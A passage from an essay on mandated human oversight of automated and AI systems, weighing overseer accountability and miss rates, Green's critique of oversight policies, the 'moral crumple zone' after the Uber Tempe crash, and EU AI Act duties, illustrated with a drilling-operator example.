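A duty of oversight makes somebody responsible for stopping the system. Without it, each person in a control room may assume that someone else is watching. The experiments in Stein's review partly support this, since people who felt personally accountable made fewer errors.

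People can also handle situations that designers did not foresee. Mitchell and colleagues, who are critical of current oversight, accept that testers can't list every sequence of actions an agent might take, so someone has to judge its behaviour while it runs. Even an inattentive overseer has some value, since an operator with the 43% miss rate from the first capsule experiment still catches more than half of the errors.

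Critics reply that having an overseer can make an organisation careless elsewhere. The researcher Johannes Walter objects in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* that too many people treat human oversight as a panacea and stop worrying about the AI. Green (2022) reviewed 41 policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* and concluded that people are often unable to do what the policies expect of them, and that the policies make it easier to justify using flawed systems.

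Whether an overseer reduces the risk therefore depends on what the company does with its other safeguards. Suppose an AI system gives 10 wrong outputs a year and an automatic check would stop 90% of them, leaving 1. Adding an operator who independently misses 40% of errors would reduce that to 0.4. But if the company skips the check because it has an operator, 4 errors get through, more than with the check alone.

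A defender of mandated oversight can answer that the fault lies with companies that drop other safeguards. A law could require an operator in addition to those safeguards and forbid companies from relying on the operator without evidence. Functional safety standards already do part of this by limiting how much risk reduction can be credited to human action. Green's proposal, which is compatible with such a law, would require institutions to justify their use of an algorithm in advance, show evidence that the planned oversight works, and submit the decision to democratic review.

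Green's evidence comes from government decisions, such as those in courts and welfare offices, where an official may never learn that a prediction was wrong. A driller, by contrast, can see gas entering the well within minutes. Green may therefore be too pessimistic about people's ability to detect errors in processes with clear physical signs, though his pessimism applies better to the early pressure estimate, when there is little to see.

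Another objection is that oversight shifts blame. Elish (2019) introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for an automated system they could barely control. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the impact of a crash to protect the driver, the nearest human absorbs the blame and protects the company and its technology. After the Tempe crash, prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, while the operator was charged and later pleaded guilty to endangerment. She was at fault, but Uber had weakened the other safeguards.

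The AI Act partly addresses this problem because its duties fall on providers and deployers, not on the driller personally. A company that assigned an exhausted driller to watch three systems, without the authority to stop them, would breach its duty to provide support and authority. That doesn't protect the driller from dismissal or criminal charges. Mitchell and colleagues want companies to rotate overseers, train them to recognise fatigue and give them regular practice in the underlying work. They also want developers to build in pauses that make people think before approving something.

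What the company can prove after an accident matters to the driller. A signed job description proves that somebody was assigned to watch. Records of earlier drills would show whether people in that job could catch such an error in the time they had, and so whether it was reasonable to expect this driller to catch it.
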